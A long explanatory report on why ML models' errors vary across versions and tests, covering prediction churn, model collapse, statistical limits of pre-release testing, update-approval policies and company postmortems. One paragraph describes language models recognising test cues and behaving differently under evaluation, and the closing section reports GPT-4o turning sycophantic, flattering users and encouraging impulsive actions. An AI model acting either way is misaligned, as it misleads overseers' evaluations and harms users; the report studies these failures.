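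The accuracy of the MNIST models had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. At one size of change, the program certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars models, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and between 4.9 and 11.8 points for certified robustness, depending on the size of change.

Chance explains part of this variation. If certification were independent between images, the share certified out of 100 would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The MNIST figure is almost six times that, so some seeds really did produce more robust models. Consistent with this, when the images were split into halves, the MNIST models that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. Most of the Mars figures lie between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to what independent results could produce,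 and the correlations between halves fell as low as 0.31.

The contrast with accuracy also comes partly from the study's design, because Le and Cao stopped training each model as soon as it reached a set accuracy on the test data, which kept the differences in accuracy small. A missing certificate is not an error, because the program may have run out of time or the harmful change may never occur in practice.

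Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's reassuring result extends to certified robustness, and the MNIST data support their doubt. The two findings are compatible because ordinary training selects for accuracy but not directly for robustness. The versions therefore end up with similar accuracy but can differ in robustness.

### Prediction churn

Prediction churn is the share of cases on which two versions give different outputs. The cases that matter to users are usually those where one version is right and the other is wrong. For two versions that are each 90% accurate, the share of such cases is 0% if they fail on the same cases, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% if their errors are independent, and 20% if their errors never overlap. In all three scenarios, each version's error variance is 0.09, counting an error as 1 and a correct output as 0.

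Churn undoes what users have learned about where a system fails. After an update that leaves its overall accuracy unchanged, a translation tool that used to mishandle contracts might translate them well but mishandle patents.

A "negative flip" is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted these flips in five updates of small open language models, using tests of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The new versions got wrong between 2.6% and 55.2% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly, depending on the update and the test.

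The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 is the clearest case of a model's errors changing while its accuracy stays nearly the same. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 0.6 points. But the new version got 277 of the 951 previously correct questions wrong, or 29%. Since accuracy fell so little, it must also have correctly answered about 259 questions that the old version got wrong. Correctness therefore changed on about 18% of the 3,000 questions.

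These models answered only about a third of the questions correctly, so some of the flips were probably lucky guesses that the new version didn't repeat. In the Llama update, the old model's confidence was lower on a flipped question than on a preserved one 84% of the time, which supports this explanation. On programming tasks, low confidence was often little better than chance at identifying the flips, so they are harder for users to anticipate.

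In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested successive versions of newer models, including commercial ones. They had each version grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. One prompt, UMBRELA, asked for the grade directly, while another, EXAM, had the model rate how well the passage answered a fixed set of questions.

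With UMBRELA, updating Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of judgements from right to wrong, and updating GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of previously correct judgements, but their accuracy figures fit only if the percentages are shares of all judgements. GPT accuracy fell from about 58% to about 37%, so GPT-5 Mini must have got wrong more than a third of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini got right. If 28.0% is a share of all judgements, it equals nearly half of those that GPT-4o Mini got right.

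Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini tests three times and found that overall accuracy barely changed. Individual judgements may still have changed, because changes in both directions can cancel out. Random variation between runs could explain some of the 2.3%, but it could hardly explain the fall in GPT accuracy.

Flip counts don't measure error variance, but the same study's figures show how the size of the errors changed. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash under the EXAM prompt, errors on the 2019 queries became rarer but larger. The share of exactly correct grades rose from 44.8% to 52.2%, while the average size of the error over all judgements barely changed, from 0.730 to 0.718 grades. Dividing that average by the share of wrong judgements gives the average error among wrong grades, which rose from 1.32 to 1.50 grades. On the 2020 queries, it rose from 1.33 to 1.39.

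### When a model shapes its successor's data

A deployed model often influences the data that developers use to train the next version. Depending on how it does so, it can make errors grow, fade or concentrate on rare cases.

Suppose a bank learns whether applicants repay only if its model approves them. The model approves 1,000 people from one group and 10 from another, and 10% of each group would default. The estimated default rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point for the first group and 9.5 for the second. If the next version is trained on these outcomes, its errors will be far more variable for the second group.

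Some mistakes are also harder to correct than others. If the bank underestimates a group's default rate, it lends to more of the group's members and soon gets data that reveal the mistake. If it overestimates the rate, it stops lending to them and gets no new data. After several versions, most of the remaining errors for small groups will be overestimates.

Feedback can also produce swings. Suppose a traffic app retrains daily and predicts that a road's delay will be the same as yesterday's. The forecast and the actual delay match only at 20 minutes. For every minute the forecast is above 20, enough drivers avoid the road to push the actual delay k minutes below 20, and the reverse happens when the forecast is below 20. Each retraining therefore multiplies the forecast's distance from 20 by −k.

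If the first forecast is 28 minutes and k is 0.5, the distance goes from 8 to −4 to 2, and the errors fade. If k is 1.2, it goes from 8 to −9.6 to about 11.5. Errors grow like this when people respond more than one-for-one to the forecast, until something else limits them. In both cases the errors alternate between too high and too low, so a long-run average would hide much of the problem. Economists call this pattern the cobweb model and have used it to explain swings in crop prices.

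Something different can happen when models learn from text or images that earlier models generated. Suppose a model consists only of a mean and a variance, and each successor is fitted to n outputs of the one before. Calculating the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean makes it too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. Starting from a variance of σ², the expected variance after t generations is

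σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 outputs per generation, half of the variance is lost after 69 generations. The mean drifts at random, and the variance of this drift, σ²[1 − (1 − 1/n)^t], equals the variance that the outputs have lost. If several companies did this separately, each company's outputs would become more uniform, while the companies' models would differ more from one another.

Researchers call this narrowing "model collapse." Rare material tends to disappear first. A type of text that makes up 1% of the outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. As the outputs become less varied, the model makes more errors on requests for that type of text, but this would barely change the average error rate over all requests.

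Adding real data limits the collapse. In the same example, if each training item has a one-in-ten chance of being real, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value. Whether feedback is a danger in practice therefore depends on how much independent data developers keep adding. These calculations use simple models and do not show how often such feedback occurs in deployed systems.

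### Whether newer models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues examined whether AI agents have become more consistent from one run to the next as they have advanced. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 among the latest. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

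Besides outcome consistency, the researchers measured whether an agent took the same types of action in each run, whether it took them in the same order, and how much its resource use varied. Agents chose similar types of action but often in a different order. The amount of computation varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The overall reliability score measures more than spread, because it combines consistency with calibration and with resistance to faults and rephrased requests. The newest models did not reliably improve in outcome consistency on both tests, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

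Some of this is unsurprising, because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success. If an agent's chance of success on a hard task rises from 5% to 50%, its long-run score on that task falls from 0.81 to 0. If the chance then rises to 95%, the score returns to 0.81. A more capable model can therefore be less consistent, because it sometimes succeeds at tasks that the earlier model almost always failed.

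The settings also differed between models. The researchers removed deliberate randomness where they could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do not offer that setting. The researchers ran those models at their default settings, which may have made some newer models look less consistent. Even so, the study does not support the assumption that a more accurate replacement will also behave more consistently.

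### Reducing the differences between versions

Retraining can also reduce error variance. In the earlier example of concept drift, the correct answers fell by 5 for a tenth of cases, which added 2.25 to the variance. Retraining on enough new data from those cases would remove this extra variance but would also introduce a new random deviation. The update reduces the overall variance if this deviation adds less variance than retraining removes.

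Developers can also average the predictions of several models. Split the deviation into a part D that comes from the training data and a part S that comes from the seed. If K models share the same data but have different seeds, the variance of their average is

Var(D) + Var(S)/K

Averaging models reduces only the part of their error that comes from the random seeds. An experiment by Jordan fits this. Removing 80% of the training images lowered accuracy to about 87.5%, and so did removing data augmentation (random changes to images during training). But removing augmentation produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs. Combining many models trained without augmentation raised accuracy to 91.2%, while combining models trained on the reduced data raised it only to 89.8%.

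On yes-or-no tasks, developers can combine the models' answers by majority vote. If each model independently has a 70% chance of being right on a case, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If the chance is only 30%, the majority is right 16% of the time. Voting makes the answer more stable in both cases, but in the second it also makes the system wrong more often.

Developers can also train the new version to stay close to the old one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that starts by requiring the rate of negative flips to be zero or below a fixed limit. This requirement is hard to optimize directly, so developers instead add a penalty for departing from the old model's predictions, a technique known as distillation. Other methods choose between the two versions' predictions case by case or combine them. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes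 weight interpolation, which blends the parameters of the two versions and is intended to keep the update's gains while reducing negative flips.

Serving the average of the old and new versions' predictions can reduce both random error and the change caused by an update. Suppose the two versions have independent deviations, each with a variance of 1. Averaging lowers the deviation variance to 0.5 and the average squared change from the old version's output from 2 to 0.5. But if the old version has a bias that the new one has corrected, averaging brings half of it back. Staying close to the old version's output therefore works best when its errors were mostly random.

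Keeping the old version as a fallback has a similar limit. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of cases that seemed most likely to be negative flips back to the old model. Only one of the three combinations of update and test they reported showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of 164 programming problems. In the other two, going back to the old model lost at least as many correct answers as it regained.

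## Why tests before release say little about later variation

Before releasing a new version, developers usually run it on a fixed set of test cases and check that its average error is low enough. This can measure the average accurately, but it provides much less information about how errors will vary between days, users or later versions. Adding more test cases of the same kind often doesn't help.

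### One test period is a single draw

Suppose a developer tests a system on 10,000 cases from a single day and finds an error rate of 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 5.4%. But that interval applies only to that day's conditions. If the true rate varies between days with a standard deviation of 1 point, the rate on another day could easily be 2 points higher or lower. Testing a million cases from the same day would cut the standard error to 0.02 points but still wouldn't show how much the rate varies between days.

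The best remedy is to test on several past periods. An estimate of the long-run average from the single day has a standard error of 1.02 points once the variation between days is included. If the developer takes 500 cases from each of 20 days, the standard error falls to 0.31 points, and a standard test for overdispersion would detect the daily variation about three times in four. Taking 100 cases from each of 100 days would lower the standard error slightly more, to 0.24 points, but the test would detect the variation only about 40% of the time, because chance obscures the real differences when there are so few cases per day.

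The periods have to stay in time order, so that the model trains only on data from before each test period. If the developer splits the data at random, the model trains on the same days it is tested on, and the test hides the effects of change. Consecutive days also tend to share conditions, so testing on 20 days spread over a year usually reveals more than testing on 20 in a row. For language models, the training text may also contain the answers to questions about earlier periods. Finally, tests on past periods can't cover kinds of change that have not happened yet.

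### A variance takes more cases to measure

Even under constant conditions, a small test gives only a rough estimate of the spread of errors. The estimate's precision depends on how common very large errors are, which statisticians measure with the kurtosis, k. It is 3 for a normal distribution and was 9 in the earlier ARCH example.

The sample variance is an average of n squared distances. Each squared distance has a variance of (k − 1)σ⁴, where σ² is the true error variance, so the relative standard error of the sample variance is about

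√((k − 1)/n)

With 200 cases, the relative standard error is 10% for normal errors and 20% when k = 9. The formula assumes independent errors, but large errors cluster in the ARCH example, so 200 consecutive forecasts would give a relative standard error of about 35%.

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in error variance after an update, with a 5% false alarm rate. If the two versions run on separate cases, each needs about 750 cases when errors are normal and about 3,000 when k = 9. Running both versions on the same cases greatly reduces the number needed, because much of the scatter is common to both. If the errors are normal and the correlation between the two versions' errors is 0.9, about 140 cases are enough.

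Rare, very large errors are harder to detect. Suppose the errors normally have a variance of 1, but one case in 1,000 has an error of 50 in either direction. The true variance is then about 3.5. A test of 200 cases has an 82% chance of containing none of the large errors, and the estimated variance will then be about 1. The sample kurtosis will also be close to 3, so the formula above will not reveal the problem. The developer needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one large error.

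### Evidence that expires with each update

A system that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails at a rate p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with no failures in n trials therefore has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on its failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

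If a system handles 1,000 cases a day and makes no errors for a month, that record supports an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on its error rate. If the developer then updates the model, the count strictly speaking starts again, because the earlier cases tested a different version. With monthly updates, no version runs long enough to support a stronger claim.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. To have an 80% chance of showing that it was 20% safer than human drivers, if it really was, the fleet would need to drive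 about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years. More common outcomes take far less driving to test. For reported injuries, the fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without one.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates in the billions rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. But the approximation works well for the 11 billion figure, because a fleet would be expected to have about 99 deaths over that distance. The 275 million figure does not use the approximation.

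Fleets have since grown, and the robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. But according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. It added about 50 million miles in three months, and at that pace it would need more than 16 months without an update to drive 275 million miles on one software version. Waymo judges each release candidate separately before putting it on the road and uses the mileage record as a check afterwards.

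Waymo's record is strong evidence of its average crash rate but weaker evidence of how much that rate varies. The rate of crashes with injuries ranged from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Some cities had so few crashes that chance alone could produce differences of this size, so the record is not enough to determine whether the underlying rate varies between the five areas it covers.

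The rule of three is also unreliable if failures cluster. Suppose a system never fails on nine days out of ten but fails on 10% of cases on the tenth. Its average failure rate is 1%. A test of 3,000 cases on one day has a 90% chance of finding no failures, and the rule then gives an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true average. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor has any doubt about independence, a long enough run without failures lowers confidence, because a system whose failures cluster can also produce long runs of success.

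### Carrying old evidence forward

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability tests to use the same version of the software, even though discarding all earlier evidence seems wasteful when an update is small. It says that reusing data from earlier versions of machine-learned components is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain in enough detail how the models work.

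A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Retraining can invalidate it, because even a small change in the training data can affect the model unpredictably. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues suggest working out which parts of the argument an update affects and redoing only those. If developers add a new type of object to an image classifier, for example, they would have to justify the new data and labels but might not need to re-examine the old data.

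The idea borrows from transfer learning, in which developers freeze most of a neural network and retrain the rest. However, retraining only the last layer can change the output for any input, so freezing the other layers does not guarantee unchanged behaviour. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for repeating only part of the assurance process when developers train a model in stages.

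Another approach is conservative Bayesian inference, a statistical method that Zhao, Robu and colleagues use in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). An assessor states a few beliefs about the failure rate before road testing, and the method then assumes the worst case consistent with those beliefs. Strong prior evidence can greatly reduce the miles of testing required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to pairs of failure rates, one before and one after a new version or a move to a new environment.

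The crucial belief is that the change has not made the system worse. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version's failure rate was below a limit, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new version's failure rate is also below the limit. More evidence about the old version can raise this lower bound to at most 90%.

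*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit for self-driving cars that move to a new operating environment. Evidence from before the move raises confidence, but the gain levels off. The paper leaves software updates to future work, and they are probably the harder case. Sheng and Lu's count of negative flips showed that an update can make many correct answers wrong while barely changing accuracy, so a belief that the new version is "no worse" needs separate evidence. Even if that belief is correct, it concerns only the average failure rate, and a new version with the same rate could fail on different cases or in larger clusters.

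Zhao and colleagues also modelled the trend across versions. They applied software reliability growth models, which describe how failure rates change as developers fix faults, to 51 months of Waymo's tests. They counted disengagements, when a human driver took over, as failures. This approach uses evidence from older versions without treating all versions as identical. But a forecast from this trend assumes that the next update will resemble the previous ones, so it is of little help against a single bad release.

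### Small losses that add up

Many approval tests allow a small loss in performance, because no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. In a non-inferiority test, a new version passes if the evidence shows it is not worse than a reference version by more than a fixed margin. If the margin is 1 percentage point and the reference is always the previous version, ten updates can pass and together lose almost 10 points. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

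Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated updates to diagnostic software. They were responding to a proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration to let manufacturers release updates under rules agreed in advance. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

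One simulation was designed to provoke bio-creep. Each proposed version lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating between the two. Any single update was therefore acceptable, but each consecutive pair lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version approved about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from about 0.79 to 0.72, and specificity fell by almost as much. A policy that always compared proposals with the original version kept both measures at about 0.78.

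Comparing each proposed version with the original has a different weakness, which is that it can approve a version worse than the one it replaces. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Almost all of them were still better than the original, so this policy approved about 42 updates, and performance rose and fell with them. Its final sensitivity was 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the policy that used the latest version as its reference.

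Feng and colleagues' preferred policies require each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved earlier, which worked well in both simulations. These policies also limit errors from repeated testing. If each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of wrongly approving at least one of 20 is 64%. One of the policies therefore divides a fixed allowance for wrong approvals among all the tests in a moving window of time, but this slows progress. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753 under this policy, compared with 0.790 when every update was approved.

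These guarantees require stable conditions. When the ranking of versions changed over time, the same policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, while keeping the first version would have given 0.77. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) therefore studies rules for approving updates when the data change over time.

The simulations follow each version's average performance, so the swings in the second simulation show spread between versions, not within one. Spread within a version can also grow over successive updates while the average stays the same. Suppose a system starts with an error rate of 5% for everyone, and each update lowers the rate by 0.5 points for 90% of users and raises it by 4.5 points for the other 10%. After five updates, the rates are 2.5% and 27.5%, but the average is still 5%. A test that compared each version's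 average with the original's would pass every version, even if it allowed no decline. Feng and colleagues note that approval rules can set a minimum accuracy for each subgroup, which would catch this problem if the developer knows which subgroups to check.

### Test conditions and real use

All the calculations so far assume that test cases resemble real ones. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), this assumption matters especially for rare cases, because training to minimize average error tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. This often causes problems when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital moves to a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

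One safeguard is a novelty detector, which warns operators about inputs unlike the training data. Developers can test it only on novelties they have already thought of. The National Academies' report concludes that the detector's validity depends on the assumption that the training data varies in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before deployment. A detector trained only on cars of different colours and sizes may miss a vehicle that is unusual in some other way.

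Some language models also detect cues that they are being tested, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually tidy request, and may change their behavior in response. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of the cases it treats as tests and in 6% of all others. If it recognizes three-quarters of the test cases, the measured error rate will be 3%, half the rate in real use. Adding more test cases of the same kind would only make the 3% estimate more precise. Developers can remove many cues by building tests from recorded user requests, but they cannot easily confirm that they have removed them all.

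### What better tests can do

A developer who wants to know how much the next retraining might change the errors can train several versions with different random seeds. Comparing them also reveals some of the underspecification that can't be seen in a single version. If the results are roughly normally distributed, ten seeds give an estimate of the standard deviation between versions to within about 24%, and five seeds to within about 35%. For very large models, even five full training runs would be too expensive, so developers may have to vary the seed only in the last stage of training, which leaves out any differences that arise earlier.

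Repeated runs of one version measure how much its answers to the same question vary, which a single run per question cannot do. But they do little to improve the estimate of average accuracy. At the median correlation of 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues found, running every problem five times reduces the variance of the average by only 21%, about as much as adding 26% more problems would. The extra runs are still worthwhile if users care about consistency.

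Stress tests change the conditions, for example by darkening images or rewording requests. A simpler form measures the error rate separately for each type of case, then recalculates the overall rate for a different mix. In the earlier example of routine and hard cases, a developer could have predicted before release how much a larger share of hard cases would raise the overall error rate. These tests cover only changes that someone has thought of in advance.

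A canary release avoids that limitation by giving the new version to a small share of real users. Suppose a service handles 100,000 cases a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. The developer needs about 3,100 cases with known correct answers for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6%, again with a 5% false alarm rate. That takes just over three days if the answers arrive promptly. The old version handles the rest of the traffic on the same days, so a change in conditions that affects both versions equally does not distort the comparison.

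A three-day canary release provides only three samples of the variation between days, however many cases it handles each day. An estimate of the daily standard deviation from those three days would have a relative error of about 50%. A canary release can therefore show quickly that a new version is worse on average, but a change in its day-to-day variation may take weeks to appear.

Developers can respond by releasing a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping". Each stage limits how much the cars drive, and if they operate safely, the developer can conservatively estimate the chance of no failures over a limited period ahead. Early failures then affect fewer people, and the developer collects evidence under real conditions. Frequent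 updates undermine this approach because each new version must repeat the stages unless the developer can justify carrying over the earlier evidence.

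## Releases whose problems passed the tests

Two postmortems (accounts of what went wrong with a release and why) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and one from OpenAI describe problems that the companies' tests missed and that reached users. In the Anthropic cases, the faults were in the serving system, which is everything between the model's parameters and the user, such as hardware, routing, prompts, tools and settings. The parameters themselves were not at fault. In a fourth case, OpenAI cancelled a release after its tests found problems.

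### Anthropic's serving bugs, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time. From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were configured for much longer inputs, of up to 1 million tokens (words or parts of words). On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how requests are shared among servers (load balancing), and the misrouted share grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

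The second bug, a misconfiguration that went live on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English could find Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third bug came from new code for choosing tokens. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving software then looks for the most probable ones. Some of its calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong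 results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the hardware processes together). The same prompt could therefore work on one request and fail on the next, which widened the spread of answers to a single question.

The harm was uneven. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also sells access to Claude, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004% of requests. The other two bugs did not affect either service. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one misrouted message. Some of them fared much worse than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too.

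An illustrative calculation shows how much sticky routing can matter. Suppose that a misrouted request loses 20 points of quality on a 100-point scale, that the system misroutes 16% of requests, and that each user sends 100 requests. The average falls by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points however the routing works. If the system routes each request independently, the standard deviation of the loss between users is

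20 × √(0.16 × 0.84/100) ≈ 0.7 points

so nearly everyone loses between 1.7 and 4.7 points. If each user instead stays on one server throughout, 16% of users lose the full 20 points and the rest lose nothing. The standard deviation between users is then 20 × √(0.16 × 0.84), or about 7.3 points, which is ten times as large. Across all requests, the variance of the loss is about 54 in both scenarios. Sticky routing moves that variance from within users to between them, so an analyst can see the difference only if the logs identify the user.

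Real routing probably lay between these extremes. If stickiness lasts for one conversation, and each user has 10 conversations of 10 requests, the standard deviation between users is about 2.3 points. The share of users with at least one misrouted request is nearly 100% if each request is routed independently, 83% if routing is sticky within a conversation and 16% if it is permanently sticky for each user. This share falls as the harm becomes more concentrated, so Anthropic's figure of 30% is a poor guide to how badly the affected users fared. Anthropic did not publish the loss of quality per misrouted request, which outsiders would need to calculate the real variance. The published shares show that the risk of a degraded answer differed between users, platforms and hours.

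Anthropic normally checks releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers, and deploys first to small canary groups. The evaluations missed the decline users were reporting. According to Anthropic, they were too noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still complete a test task after making one. The company also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they could detect routing errors that a test bypassing the production router cannot.

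The postmortem does not explain how each bug got past the canary groups, but the figures suggest how the misrouting bug may have done so. If it initially had a severe effect on only 0.8% of users and none on the rest, a canary group of 100 users would have had a 45% chance of including none of those affected. In the illustration above, the average loss at that stage would be only 0.16 points, too small for most tests to distinguish from chance. The problem then grew because of a load-balancing change that did not look like a risk to answer quality. A fault that depends on how all the servers share traffic may also not appear when only a few run the new settings.

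Users' complaints eventually led Anthropic to the bugs. The first complaints, in early August, were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the problem looked like random degradation. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples and reproduce the faults.

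Anthropic corrected the routing in September, rolled back the other two changes and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient. It added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the serving software. It also promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening users' privacy.

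### Changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The following spring, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the product. The changes did not affect developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

| Change | In effect | Who was exposed | Tests before release |
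|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits on most tasks |
| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | No decline in several weeks of testing |

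Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, it occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Changing the default to medium largely avoided these waits and made response times less variable, though it slightly lowered average quality. The tests showed this loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

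Anthropic intended the second change to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, to make resuming faster and cheaper. A bug caused the software to delete it again on every later turn. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. As the deletions continued, the model had less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored copies of earlier text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

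The third change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives a model before the user's request. The new instruction was to write no more than 25 words between tool uses, and no more than 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more.

A user's experience therefore depended on the model, the settings, the week and whether they took long breaks. In late March, users who kept the default effort and returned to an old session after a long break had two problems at once, while those who had chosen high effort and worked without long breaks had neither. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was in effect for users who had installed the latest fix.

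Among changes like these, the one that lowers average quality most may add little to the differences between users. Suppose one change lowers quality by 5 points for 80% of users and another, independently, lowers it by 15 points for 10%. The average falls by 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 points. A shift of d points that affects a share w of users adds w(1 − w)d² to the variance between users, so the first change adds 4 and the second adds 20.25. The second change causes just over a quarter of the fall in the average but 84% of the added variance.

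Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Even when staff tested public builds, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause. It credits users who sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

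During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of them, the length limits lowered the average score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not report whether the drop came from a small loss on every task or a large loss on a few.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These are changes in typical behavior over time, and they fit the causes Anthropic identified, although its postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit.

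Other figures are harder to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites a security company's chief executive who said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, a measure combining defects, security problems and task completion. She also cites tests by the company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Such small differences are weak evidence of any decline. The tests also compare different models, so they cannot show how the product changes affected a single model.

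Afterwards, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public build, and that it would run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce quality will go out gradually, after a longer trial period. The company also tried its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the deletion bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. Anthropic is now giving the reviewer access to more code.

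### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's case involved new training rather than a fault in the serving system. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

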